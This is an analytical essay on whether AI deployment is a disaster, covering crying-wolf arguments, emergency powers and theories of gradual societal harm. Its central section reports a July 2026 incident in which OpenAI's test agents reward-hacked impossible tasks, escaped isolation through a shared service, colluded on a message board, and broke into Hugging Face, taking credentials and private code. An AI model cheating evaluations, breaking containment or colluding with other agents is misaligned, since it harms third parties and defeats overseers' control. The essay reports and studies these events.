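These precedents also concern dangers that people expected, so they are useful against arguments for restricting AI because of what it might do. Researchers can check claims about present harm against payroll data or hospital records, regardless of what people thought about encryption in 1995.

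### Crying wolf

Constant alarm about AI may also wear out the public's attention, so that people ignore a warning when it matters. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has made this argument, comparing the alarm to crying wolf. Epic's sepsis tool illustrates how this might happen, since a doctor who gets too many false alerts may start to dismiss them all, including the few that are correct.

Public opinion about AI seems to shift for poor reasons. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after GPT-5's release in 2025, apparently because people found the model disappointing. This puzzled them, because they had argued that AI's effects would be gradual even if its abilities kept growing quickly. Readers who had been told to expect something world-changing seem to have taken one disappointing release as evidence that there was little to worry about.

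On the other hand, people can become alarmed again fairly easily. After years of warnings about AI, Ofcom still contacted X within days of the surge in sexualised images, and a single television film had earlier moved the British government to act on asbestos. Repeated warnings can lose their force, but a vivid case seems able to restore it. A fable isn't enough evidence to conclude that the public has only a fixed supply of attention.

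The argument is stronger as advice about which words to use. A hospital can make its alerts more useful by ranking them and reserving the loudest alarm for the rare cases when someone must come at once. The OECD's terms for AI form a similar ranking, with "disaster" at the top. Anyone who calls the hiring gap for young workers a disaster will have no stronger word left if half of them lose their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues choose their words more carefully. They compare young workers to the canaries that once warned miners of gas, but their first finding is that job losses are not widespread.

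### Who gains power from talk of catastrophe

People who believe AI will cause a catastrophe may give a great deal of power to whoever promises to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a danger of what they call extraordinary intervention. They consider a policy more extraordinary if it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations and executive orders.

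They expect such powers to grow. A government that licenses the most capable models this year would have to cover cheaper and smaller ones next year, as the same abilities became easier to build, and might eventually control what researchers may publish. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is difficult to make and possible to monitor, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, so controls on it would have to keep expanding. Because AI will not be the last powerful technology of this kind, the controls could become permanent.

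People who warn of catastrophe sometimes help run the response to it. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger, a researcher who warned early about AI, helped set up a British government institute that studies its risks. A government that wants advice about a danger will naturally ask people who have studied it, so their involvement is not evidence of bad faith. One could say the same of Merewether and Price, whose job was to inspect asbestos factories.

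A stronger reply is that leaving AI alone also gives someone power. For about a week after the surge of sexualised images began, X alone decided whether Grok would keep altering photographs of strangers, and the women in the photographs had no say. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they list the concentration of power among AI's dangers. They object to particular remedies, above all those that put control in a few hands. Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers spread information more widely, and someone who believes that AI is a disaster can support both.

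But the word "disaster" does make governments more likely to use emergency powers, because people accept that normal rules will not apply in a disaster. This is tolerable after a flood because the rules come back once the water goes down. The hiring gap has been widening for more than three years and may never end on a particular day, so a government that used emergency powers to deal with it would have no obvious moment to give them up.

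## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a long task by itself, using software tools. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone, and the company did not realise they had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July. Unlike the slow decline in hiring of young workers, this event has exact dates and detailed logs, so it is much easier to compare with Three Mile Island and Challenger.

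### Five days in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model never intended for release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part. To measure what the models could do at their best, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against hacking that customers' versions have. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which should have had no access to the internet or to one another.

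No model has solved 198 of the tasks, and some are probably impossible. Three outside researchers investigated the agents' behaviour from OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. The agents exploited a shared internal service to reach the internet and one another.

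OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. One agent sent the others hundreds of assignments. Some persuaded agents with little of their budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing.

Accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face's engineers inferred that the agents attacked the company because they expected to find the test's solutions there, according to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' messages and written reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate correct answers, but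 they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but treated helping the other agents as a good enough reason to take part. Of 533 agents already on the board, over 90 percent quickly joined. These findings make it hard to believe that the models "may not have even considered the work 'cheating'", as Fortune (2026) reported in late July, a month before the findings were published. However, the investigators had far too much text to read themselves and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

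### Damage and discovery

The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets at Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar test. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, later said at the Slush conference in Helsinki that the agents had stolen no critical data. He must have meant "critical" narrowly, since private code and working credentials did leave the company.

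Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through monitoring software that uses a language model to pick out suspicious events. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous agent system but does not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the police and other authorities without knowing who was responsible.

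OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Agents were still active inside OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which set off an alert. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

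When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with other companies' commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff had to use GLM-5.2 instead, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience over restricting who can have powerful models. Hugging Face concluded only that defenders should choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, and said it was not arguing against safeguards.

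### How it compares with earlier accidents

Perrow's theory of complex, tightly coupled systems fits part of what happened. Impossible tasks, a model trained not to give up, a shared service and messages from other agents might each have been manageable alone, but together they led hundreds of agents to attack another company. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

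Much of this combination had happened before, although OpenAI calls it "rare and unexpected". In May, agents in training runs left one another notes on the same internal service and got onto the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to ExploitGym agents using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

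A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator-level control of it. The company took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents set up their new message board the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a series of signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy explains part of the failure. The staff on call saw the message board in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that it existed or why it mattered.

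Normalization of deviance is harder to show over six weeks than over NASA's five years of O-ring damage, and there is no sign that OpenAI formally accepted more risk each time. But OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a common problem in all leading models, and people who see a model cheat every day may well have taken the June alert for another routine case.

The test was not tightly coupled, so the accident was easier to prevent than the ones Perrow had in mind. OpenAI could have stopped its evaluation at any time in the two weeks before the attack and lost only some results, whereas operators at Three Mile Island could not switch off the heat that a reactor core keeps producing after shutdown. Hugging Face had much less time to react. In under 13 hours, over a weekend, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.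 Hugging Face cut off access to its own systems on 13 July, but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

It is also unclear how much of the system malfunctioned. The internal service had flaws that nobody knew about, but the alerts worked on 27 June and 5 July, and the models mostly did what their training had rewarded. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and its later review found that training had also rewarded cheating and probing for weaknesses. In one training task, an agent meant to recreate a piece of software received full credit after finding the original and copying it.

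After the attack, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its customers' versions of the models. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. This result is encouraging, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it.

Most of what is known about the warnings and the safeguards comes from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises, under an agreement that excluded the safeguards, the extent of the security damage and OpenAI's response from their investigation. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They admit that their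 wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

METR wants fuller investigations that could trace such behaviour to particular training runs. The Decoder reports that these investigations might take weeks or months. Barkett and colleagues propose the agency that investigates American air crashes as a model for AI. That agency can begin an investigation without an airline's permission.

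### Shutdowns, official inquiries and other incidents

By 23 July OpenAI had stopped working with the family of research models behind the attack, apart from one little-used version that it found and shut down on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It also disabled ExploitGym and restricted its research systems' access to the internet.

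State governments began asking questions in August. City & State PA (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding more openness from OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that his office had also been examining Anthropic, a rival AI company, over safety.

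According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of these were successful attacks. The incidents in the complaint involve the software library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and Australian government websites, from which OpenAI's models allegedly took non-public data in June. TheWrap adds that agents allegedly got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. If true, this may be a more serious harm than anything at Hugging Face, because the people in those databases had no connection with AI testing.

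CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth before safety. This is close to Turner's view that disasters incubate while an organisation ignores warnings. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Even if other laboratories share the problem, that doesn't explain why the test continued after 27 June.

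California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that a public nuisance in California is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. This definition resembles asking whose lives a disaster disrupts, but California relies heavily on potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users, so its argument is mostly about a hazard.

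The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 in total. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

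### Incident, hazard or disaster

The attack passes the cause test. AI agents chose the target and carried out the intrusion, although people at OpenAI made the attack possible, as people do in every technological disaster. An ordinary computer program given an impossible task would not have gone looking for another company's passwords, and a human employee who did so would have known it was a crime.

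The attack on Hugging Face has a clear boundary, since the activity lasted about two and a half days. The boundary is less clear if the event includes the other losses of control, which would extend it from May to at least September. The OECD's draft allows a series of events to count as one incident. The attack and the other losses of control would make a fairly convincing series because they involve one company and similar failures of containment, whereas the errors of news assistants are spread across several companies' products.

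The attack fails the disruption test because no town or profession stopped functioning. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and its staff worked around the clock, but the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on.

The attack also seems to fail the capacity test. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, as many companies do after a break-in, and had closed the weaknesses and removed the intruders by the time it announced the attack. Refusals by commercial models made the work harder, but the staff soon found a substitute. A small company without its own AI experts and computers might not have coped as well, so the attack is better evidence of Hugging Face's capacity than of society's.

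In the OECD's terms, the attack was an AI incident, because it damaged a company's property. It was probably not a serious incident, since no one was killed or hurt and any disruption of infrastructure was reversible. The case for calling it serious would be stronger if a court confirmed the alleged access to health records. Continuing to use agents that could do this, in a test environment that had already failed, was also a serious AI hazard. The same agents might have done much more damage if they had inferred that a hospital held the answers.

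### A test, not a release

The attack happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so it is poor evidence about unrestricted deployment. OpenAI had not released the research model to anyone outside the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" an experimental model in July 2026, which contradicts OpenAI's report.

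Testing caused the harm in this case, although critics of unrestricted deployment usually want companies to test their systems more before release. A law that required a hacking test before every release without regulating how companies ran it might have led to more such incidents. The relevant limits would be on development, because rules about release would not have stopped the attack. For example, companies could be required to stop a test when agents break out of it, or to tell outsiders when that happens.

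The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers development as well as use, so a critic could reasonably extend the complaint from deployment to the whole industry. But that is a different claim, and the comparison with asbestos would no longer apply, because asbestos harmed people through ordinary use.

The attack supports the weaker claim that deploying such systems with few limits would be hazardous. If OpenAI's preliminary experiments are right, the safeguards on its products prevent most of this behaviour, so removing them would be dangerous. OpenAI also expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately, and calls such attacks "a credible near-term threat". OpenAI has an interest in saying so because it sells safeguards and defensive AI, but it also had to admit that its own agents had shown such attacks were possible.

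### A Hindenburg moment

In early 2026 the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge warned that AI could have a "Hindenburg" moment, a single accident that ends confidence in a technology. The Hindenburg was a German passenger airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people. Newsreel cameras filmed the fire, and passenger airship travel ended soon afterwards.

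A moment like the Hindenburg fire need not be a disaster in the UN's sense, since the fire did not seriously disrupt life in New Jersey. An event counts as such a moment if people stop trusting the technology afterwards. The Hindenburg fire had several features that the attack on Hugging Face lacks. It killed people, and cinemas showed film of it. The danger was easy to understand, because the airship was full of hydrogen. Passengers could also cross the ocean by ship instead, and before long by aeroplane. Most people who use AI have never visited Hugging Face, and someone who stopped trusting autonomous agents could still use a chatbot.

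The companies involved did not lose confidence in AI. At Slush, Wolf used the attack to argue that defenders need open models, and OpenAI recommended "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes". Both companies depend on AI for their business, so their reactions do not show what the public thinks. Measuring whether the attack changed public opinion would require surveys with the same questions before and after July, and even then it would be hard to separate the attack's effect from that of other AI events that summer.

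The attack prompted legal action, but California is relying on general laws about business practices and nuisances, not on a new law about AI agents. Three Mile Island may be a better precedent than the Hindenburg. The American nuclear industry survived the Three Mile Island accident, but under much stricter supervision. The subpoenas and letters to OpenAI have not yet led to comparable supervision of AI.

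OpenAI has changed some of its practices since the attack. According to California's complaint, an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, whereas in July it had taken a week to connect its agents with the attack. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

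## Theories of gradual harm from AI throughout society

Some scholars think AI could do its worst damage through many changes that each seem tolerable at the time, without any event like the attack on Hugging Face, which had a date, a victim and a company to sue. Four papers published since 2024 develop this idea in detail.

Three of the papers are about existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster as the UN defines it can be far less severe, so these papers could be wrong about existential catastrophe and still support the claim that AI deployment is a disaster.

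### Many small harms and one trigger

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a sudden event, such as a superintelligent machine destroying humanity while pursuing its own goal. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. She also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

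The philosopher Kasirzadeh borrows the causal chain from systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complicated system affect one another. A disturbance begins in one place, spreads along connections, and grows as other parts of the system react to it. Past a certain threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. For example, a small trading error can set off a run of automated responses in a financial market, and the failure of one power station can spread through a grid.

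She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then a cyberattack that uses AI blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

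Most of the evidence is precedents for single links in this chain. Trading programs have amplified shocks, and governments in Greece and Poland have used spyware against political opponents or activists, but no one has seen the links connect. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the critical threshold to other work and lists as an open question which early signs would show that a society was approaching it.

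The last step, from a weakened society to an unrecoverable collapse, is the weakest. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but most of those economies and supply chains were working again within a few years.

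The hypothesis also makes the cause test harder to apply. Suppose a solar storm, rather than a cyberattack, had knocked out the grids in 2040. The trigger would be natural, and AI would only have made society vulnerable to it. Many disaster researchers would still blame AI, just as they blame weak buildings for deaths in an earthquake. But to justify this, they would have to show that the same society without AI would have survived the storm.

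### A small model of accumulation

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate when harms accumulate, not to forecast them. Suppose a society starts with the maximum resilience score of 100. Each year, harms from AI subtract some points, and ordinary repair, such as new laws, retraining and better security, restores 2. Eventually a shock removes 40 points, and the society collapses if it had fewer than 40 beforehand.

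| Harm per year | Resilience after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | First year in which the shock exceeds what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100 | 100 | 100 | Never |
| 3 points | 90 | 80 | 60 | Year 61 |
| 5 points | 70 | 40 | 0 | Year 21 |

A harm of 1 point a year never accumulates, because society repairs more than that each year. A long list of AI incidents therefore isn't enough to show that society is getting weaker. That also requires knowing how fast society recovers, which incident databases don't record.

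With 3 points of harm and 2 points of repair a year, the society declines by 1 point a year, which is hard to notice. After 40 years it could still take the shock with 20 points to spare, and people could reasonably say that the pessimists had been wrong. In the model, repair is also as useful as prevention. If the society raised its yearly repair to 3 points, its decline would stop, even if AI did as much harm as before. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's case for investing in resilience.

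The model's main simplification is that repair stays at 2 points a year whatever happens. The philosopher Adam Bales gives reasons to doubt this.

### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact and so do more damage than they would separately. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) asks whether AI could cause one. He assumes that in the coming decades, as now, no single government or company will dominate the world, change will be slow enough for people to follow, and no machines will seek unlimited resources. He also assumes that AI will keep improving and spread into most of the economy.

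His argument has three parts. The first is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. This part has become stronger since he finished the paper in February 2025. He called the hacking abilities of language models "rudimentary", which doesn't describe the agents that have since broken into Hugging Face.

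The second part is that these harms interact. Bales concentrates on one general mechanism, in which some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with all the others, and he suggests four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Dealing with one harm uses up money and staff that another may need. At the worst times of the Covid pandemic, Britain's health service had little capacity left for anything else.
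- Wealthy people can buy protection, such as treatment in a private hospital when an accident closes the public one. Those with the most power to fix a problem may then have the least reason to do so.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what has gone wrong.

The model can include this effect if repair restores 2 percent of the remaining resilience instead of a fixed 2 points, so that a weaker society repairs itself more slowly. With 3 points of harm a year, the shock then becomes fatal in year 40 instead of year 61. With 5 points, it becomes fatal in year 17 instead of year 21.

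Delay also becomes more dangerous. Suppose a society that has suffered 5 points of harm a year passes laws that cut the harm to 1 point. If it does so after 14 years, it has 52 points left, repairs slightly more than 1 point a year, and very slowly recovers. If it waits one more year, it has 48 points left, repairs slightly less than 1 point a year, and keeps declining despite the laws. In the simpler version of the model, the same laws would work in any year before the shock. Small harms alone don't make the decline irreversible, so anyone who claims that gradual harm is irreversible has to assume something like Bales's interaction.

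The third part of the argument is that the combined harm could be an existential catastrophe. A few states or companies might gain extreme and lasting power, or people might hand over most decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing. A society already in trouble would also be less able to stop AI systems that tried to seize power.

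The interaction between harms is the weakest step in the argument, because harms can also reduce one another. Bales gives the example of a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation and so prevents other harms. Similarly, Grok's sexualised images led to a new EU ban, which was in force within a year. Bales sets such effects aside, along with AI's benefits. He compares his method to NASA's studies of how a mission could fail, which don't claim that it will. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't show how likely they are.

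His theory is also hard to disprove. He expects AI to weaken states through unrest and exhaustion, but also to make totalitarian control easier. In a footnote he explains that some states could weaken and others strengthen, or one state could do both in turn. That is possible, but then neither weaker nor stronger states would be evidence against the theory.

### Institutions that no longer need people

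Kasirzadeh and Bales start from harms that most people would recognise, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to catastrophe in which nearly everyone gets what they asked for. For example, a firm replaces its accountants with cheaper software, and both the firm and its customers are satisfied with the result.

The first premise is that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and unintentionally because the systems need human labour and thought to run. A person in a rich country can buy coffee almost anywhere because people want it and can pay for it, and most of them can pay because they work. American consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the economy,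 and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century.

The second premise is that AI could eventually do nearly all human cognitive work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI is also better at the other work, workers will no longer receive most of the income, and businesses will have less reason to produce what workers want.

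Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments. A state funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive, and this has encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might become similar to a rentier state. Even dictators have needed soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated weapons would remove that protection.

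The argument about culture is more speculative. In the past, an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. If AI systems write and circulate most of what people read, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even as its human followers suffered. One small precedent is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the data used to train later models, and other companies' models can now imitate Sydney with little prompting.

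Competition drives the process, even if no AI system plots against anyone. A company that insists on having a person approve every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a cautious government will worry about falling behind its rivals. The obvious remedies can also shift the problem from one part of society to another. If AI takes people's jobs, for instance, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then rely on the state for income while it was ceasing to need them.

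*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of the argument as a flowchart from capable AI to widespread use, then lost jobs, and finally people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen late in the chain, by managing how AI enters society and ensuring people's needs are met. Rules about how developers test a model would do little to prevent this harm, because the model could work perfectly and still cause it.

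The evidence for the theory is mainly historical. It supports the idea that states often treat people better when they need them, but it doesn't show that states stop serving people they no longer need. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom have stopped working. Norway was already a democracy when it became an oil producer, and it has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have votes and working relatives, and that Norway still taxes its people. These replies are fair, but they also mean that nobody has observed a state that could do without its people. The claim that such a state would neglect them is therefore the weakest step in the argument.

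Rising wages would also be consistent with the theory. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a time and collapse only shortly before full automation. They also describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people are richer than ever but have less and less say over what the economy does. Both outcomes are compatible with the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because the process does not have to happen at any particular speed.

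### Courts, universities and newspapers

The fourth argument is that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, higher education and a free press. Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, make this argument in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), which has since appeared in the UC Law Journal.

They use "institution" to mean the shared norms that guide a field of activity, rather than the organisations that work in it. Journalism, for example, is an institution, while a newspaper is an organisation. Readers trust a newspaper partly because it follows journalism's norms, such as checking facts and printing corrections. People learn and renew such norms by working together. An institution survives only while people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence.

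Hartzog and Silbey then ask what AI systems encourage people to do. They use the word "affordances" for features of an object that suggest how to use it, as the shape of a mug suggests lifting it to one's mouth. They identify three harmful affordances in AI:

- It invites people to hand over skilled tasks. Their own skills fade, and they spend their time correcting the machine's mistakes.
- It speeds up decisions by removing the moments at which someone might stop to think or object.
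- It takes the place of contact with colleagues, so people have fewer chances to argue in good faith or develop a common purpose.

Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* argues that an institution that relies on AI becomes rigid over time and loses the public's trust. According to the paper, most of this damage would come from AI that works as intended, without any misuse. The argument is similar to the comparison with asbestos, which also caused harm when used as intended.

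Robodebt is a good example of the second affordance, because its software removed the step where an officer looked into each case. But it also shows that an institution can fail badly while people are still making decisions, since officials continued the scheme for years despite legal warnings and tribunal rulings.

Hartzog and Silbey rely on sociological theory about how institutions work and on earlier research into automation, surveillance and bias. They admit that institutions were "fragile and ineffective" before AI, so it is hard to tell how much of any further decline AI is causing. Comparing institutions that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't would help show this.

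The weakest step in Hartzog and Silbey's argument is the claim that AI harms institutions "even in its most optimal deployments". They discuss a more hopeful proposal by Schmitz and Bryson, who would allow AI into a bureaucracy only if a named person remains accountable, staff can check its output, and it doesn't reduce the bureaucracy's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save money or time will take shortcuts and weaken such safeguards. This often happens, as it did with Robodebt, but it shows that good deployments are rare or hard to maintain, not that they are harmful.

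Some sympathetic readers also think the paper claims too much. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the AI critic Marcus calls it one of the most powerful articles he has read in years. But he wants "generative" added to its title because its criticisms concern current approaches, not every possible kind of AI. That word would not quite fit, since Hartzog and Silbey also cover facial recognition and automated content moderation. A favourable review in Jotwell warns that even people unenthusiastic about AI may disagree with much of the paper.

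*How AI Destroys Institutions* ends with a narrower warning than its title suggests, that institutions will dissolve "without rules to mitigate AI's cancerous spread" (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Of the four arguments, this comes closest to a claim about unrestricted deployment, because it attributes the harm to the absence of rules as well as to the technology. It also implies that rules could help, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that even the best deployments are poisonous.

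### Whether people would fight back

A common reply to these theories is that people would notice what was happening and resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) develops this reply at length against Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that their scenarios include feedback that makes the harm worse but none that would slow it down, so their societies slide towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition.

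Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters have already gone on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Jedlička adds that the political effect will be the same even if the public wrongly blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management.

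He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The EU, China and the United States have different laws and different traditions of protecting workers, so AI will spread at different speeds and have different effects in each. Europe's stronger social security might absorb a shock to employment that would cause turmoil elsewhere.

These are good reasons to expect a bumpier path, but Jedlička overstates how much the two papers leave out. Kasirzadeh's diagram of rising disruption has a zigzag line to allow for temporary recoveries, and she argues that a society's ability to correct itself declines as harms add up. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and that a state with automated surveillance could stop protests before they grew. They also expect competition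 between states to push cautious countries into following the others.

The Luddites only partly support Jedlička's argument. He concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, and the machines stayed. He also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives, and he calls such a break in social life a "social singularity". If he is right, society adapts more than the gradual theories allow, but the process of adapting could be violent enough to pass the disruption test.

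### Evidence that would count against the theories

Another objection is that nobody can test these theories. Kasirzadeh's diagram has no units on its time axis, and none of the three theories about existential catastrophe includes a date by which the decline should be visible. If nothing bad happens for twenty years, their defenders can say it is still too early to tell. Someone who warned about asbestos in 1917 could have given the same answer and would have been right, so lack of proof today doesn't make the theories false. But a theory that no observation could contradict would be little use to a government deciding what to do.

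Each theory has consequences that researchers could check. If AI is reducing resilience, recovery from similar shocks should take longer as AI use spreads. Researchers could record how long hospitals take to restore services after cyberattacks of similar size. If that time stayed the same or fell over ten years of rapid AI adoption, Kasirzadeh's hypothesis would look weaker, at least for hospitals.

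Bales's theory predicts that AI harms do more damage together than they would separately. Suppose one town loses many jobs to automation, a second suffers a campaign of AI-generated disinformation, and a third suffers both. The third town should lose much more trust and public order than the other two combined. If such towns usually lost only about as much as that total, the claim that AI harms are more than separate problems would lose much of its support.

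Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measurements, including AI's share of the economy (counted separately from labour and capital), the proportion of major business decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision. Evidence against the theory would include AI coming to do a large part of all work while people's share of national income stayed near 60 percent. Stronger evidence would be a state that raised most of its money from AI companies and still had free elections and responsive public services decades later, but no such state exists yet.

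Hartzog and Silbey's theory is the easiest to test now, since it concerns systems already in use. Researchers could compare courts or newsrooms that use AI heavily with similar ones that use little of it, checking whether staff can still do their work with the software turned off, how often managers reverse bad decisions, and how much the public trusts the results. If the institutions that use AI heavily did as well as the others after several years, that would count against the claim that AI erodes institutions by its nature. If they did worse only where managers had set no rules, the evidence would support limits on deployment rather than a general rejection of AI.

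### Whether deployment is a problem or a predicament

A predicament differs from a problem in that no solution ends it. A leaking roof is a problem because it can be repaired, whereas people in a city on a geological fault can build stronger houses but can't stop the earthquakes. The distinction matters for policy because people who mistake a predicament for a problem will keep promising to end it, and people who mistake a problem for a predicament will give up too early.

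Competition is one reason to call AI deployment a predicament. A company that gives up a useful AI system may lose customers to one that keeps it, even if both would prefer that neither used it. Governments may feel the same pressure to use AI in weapons and for economic growth.

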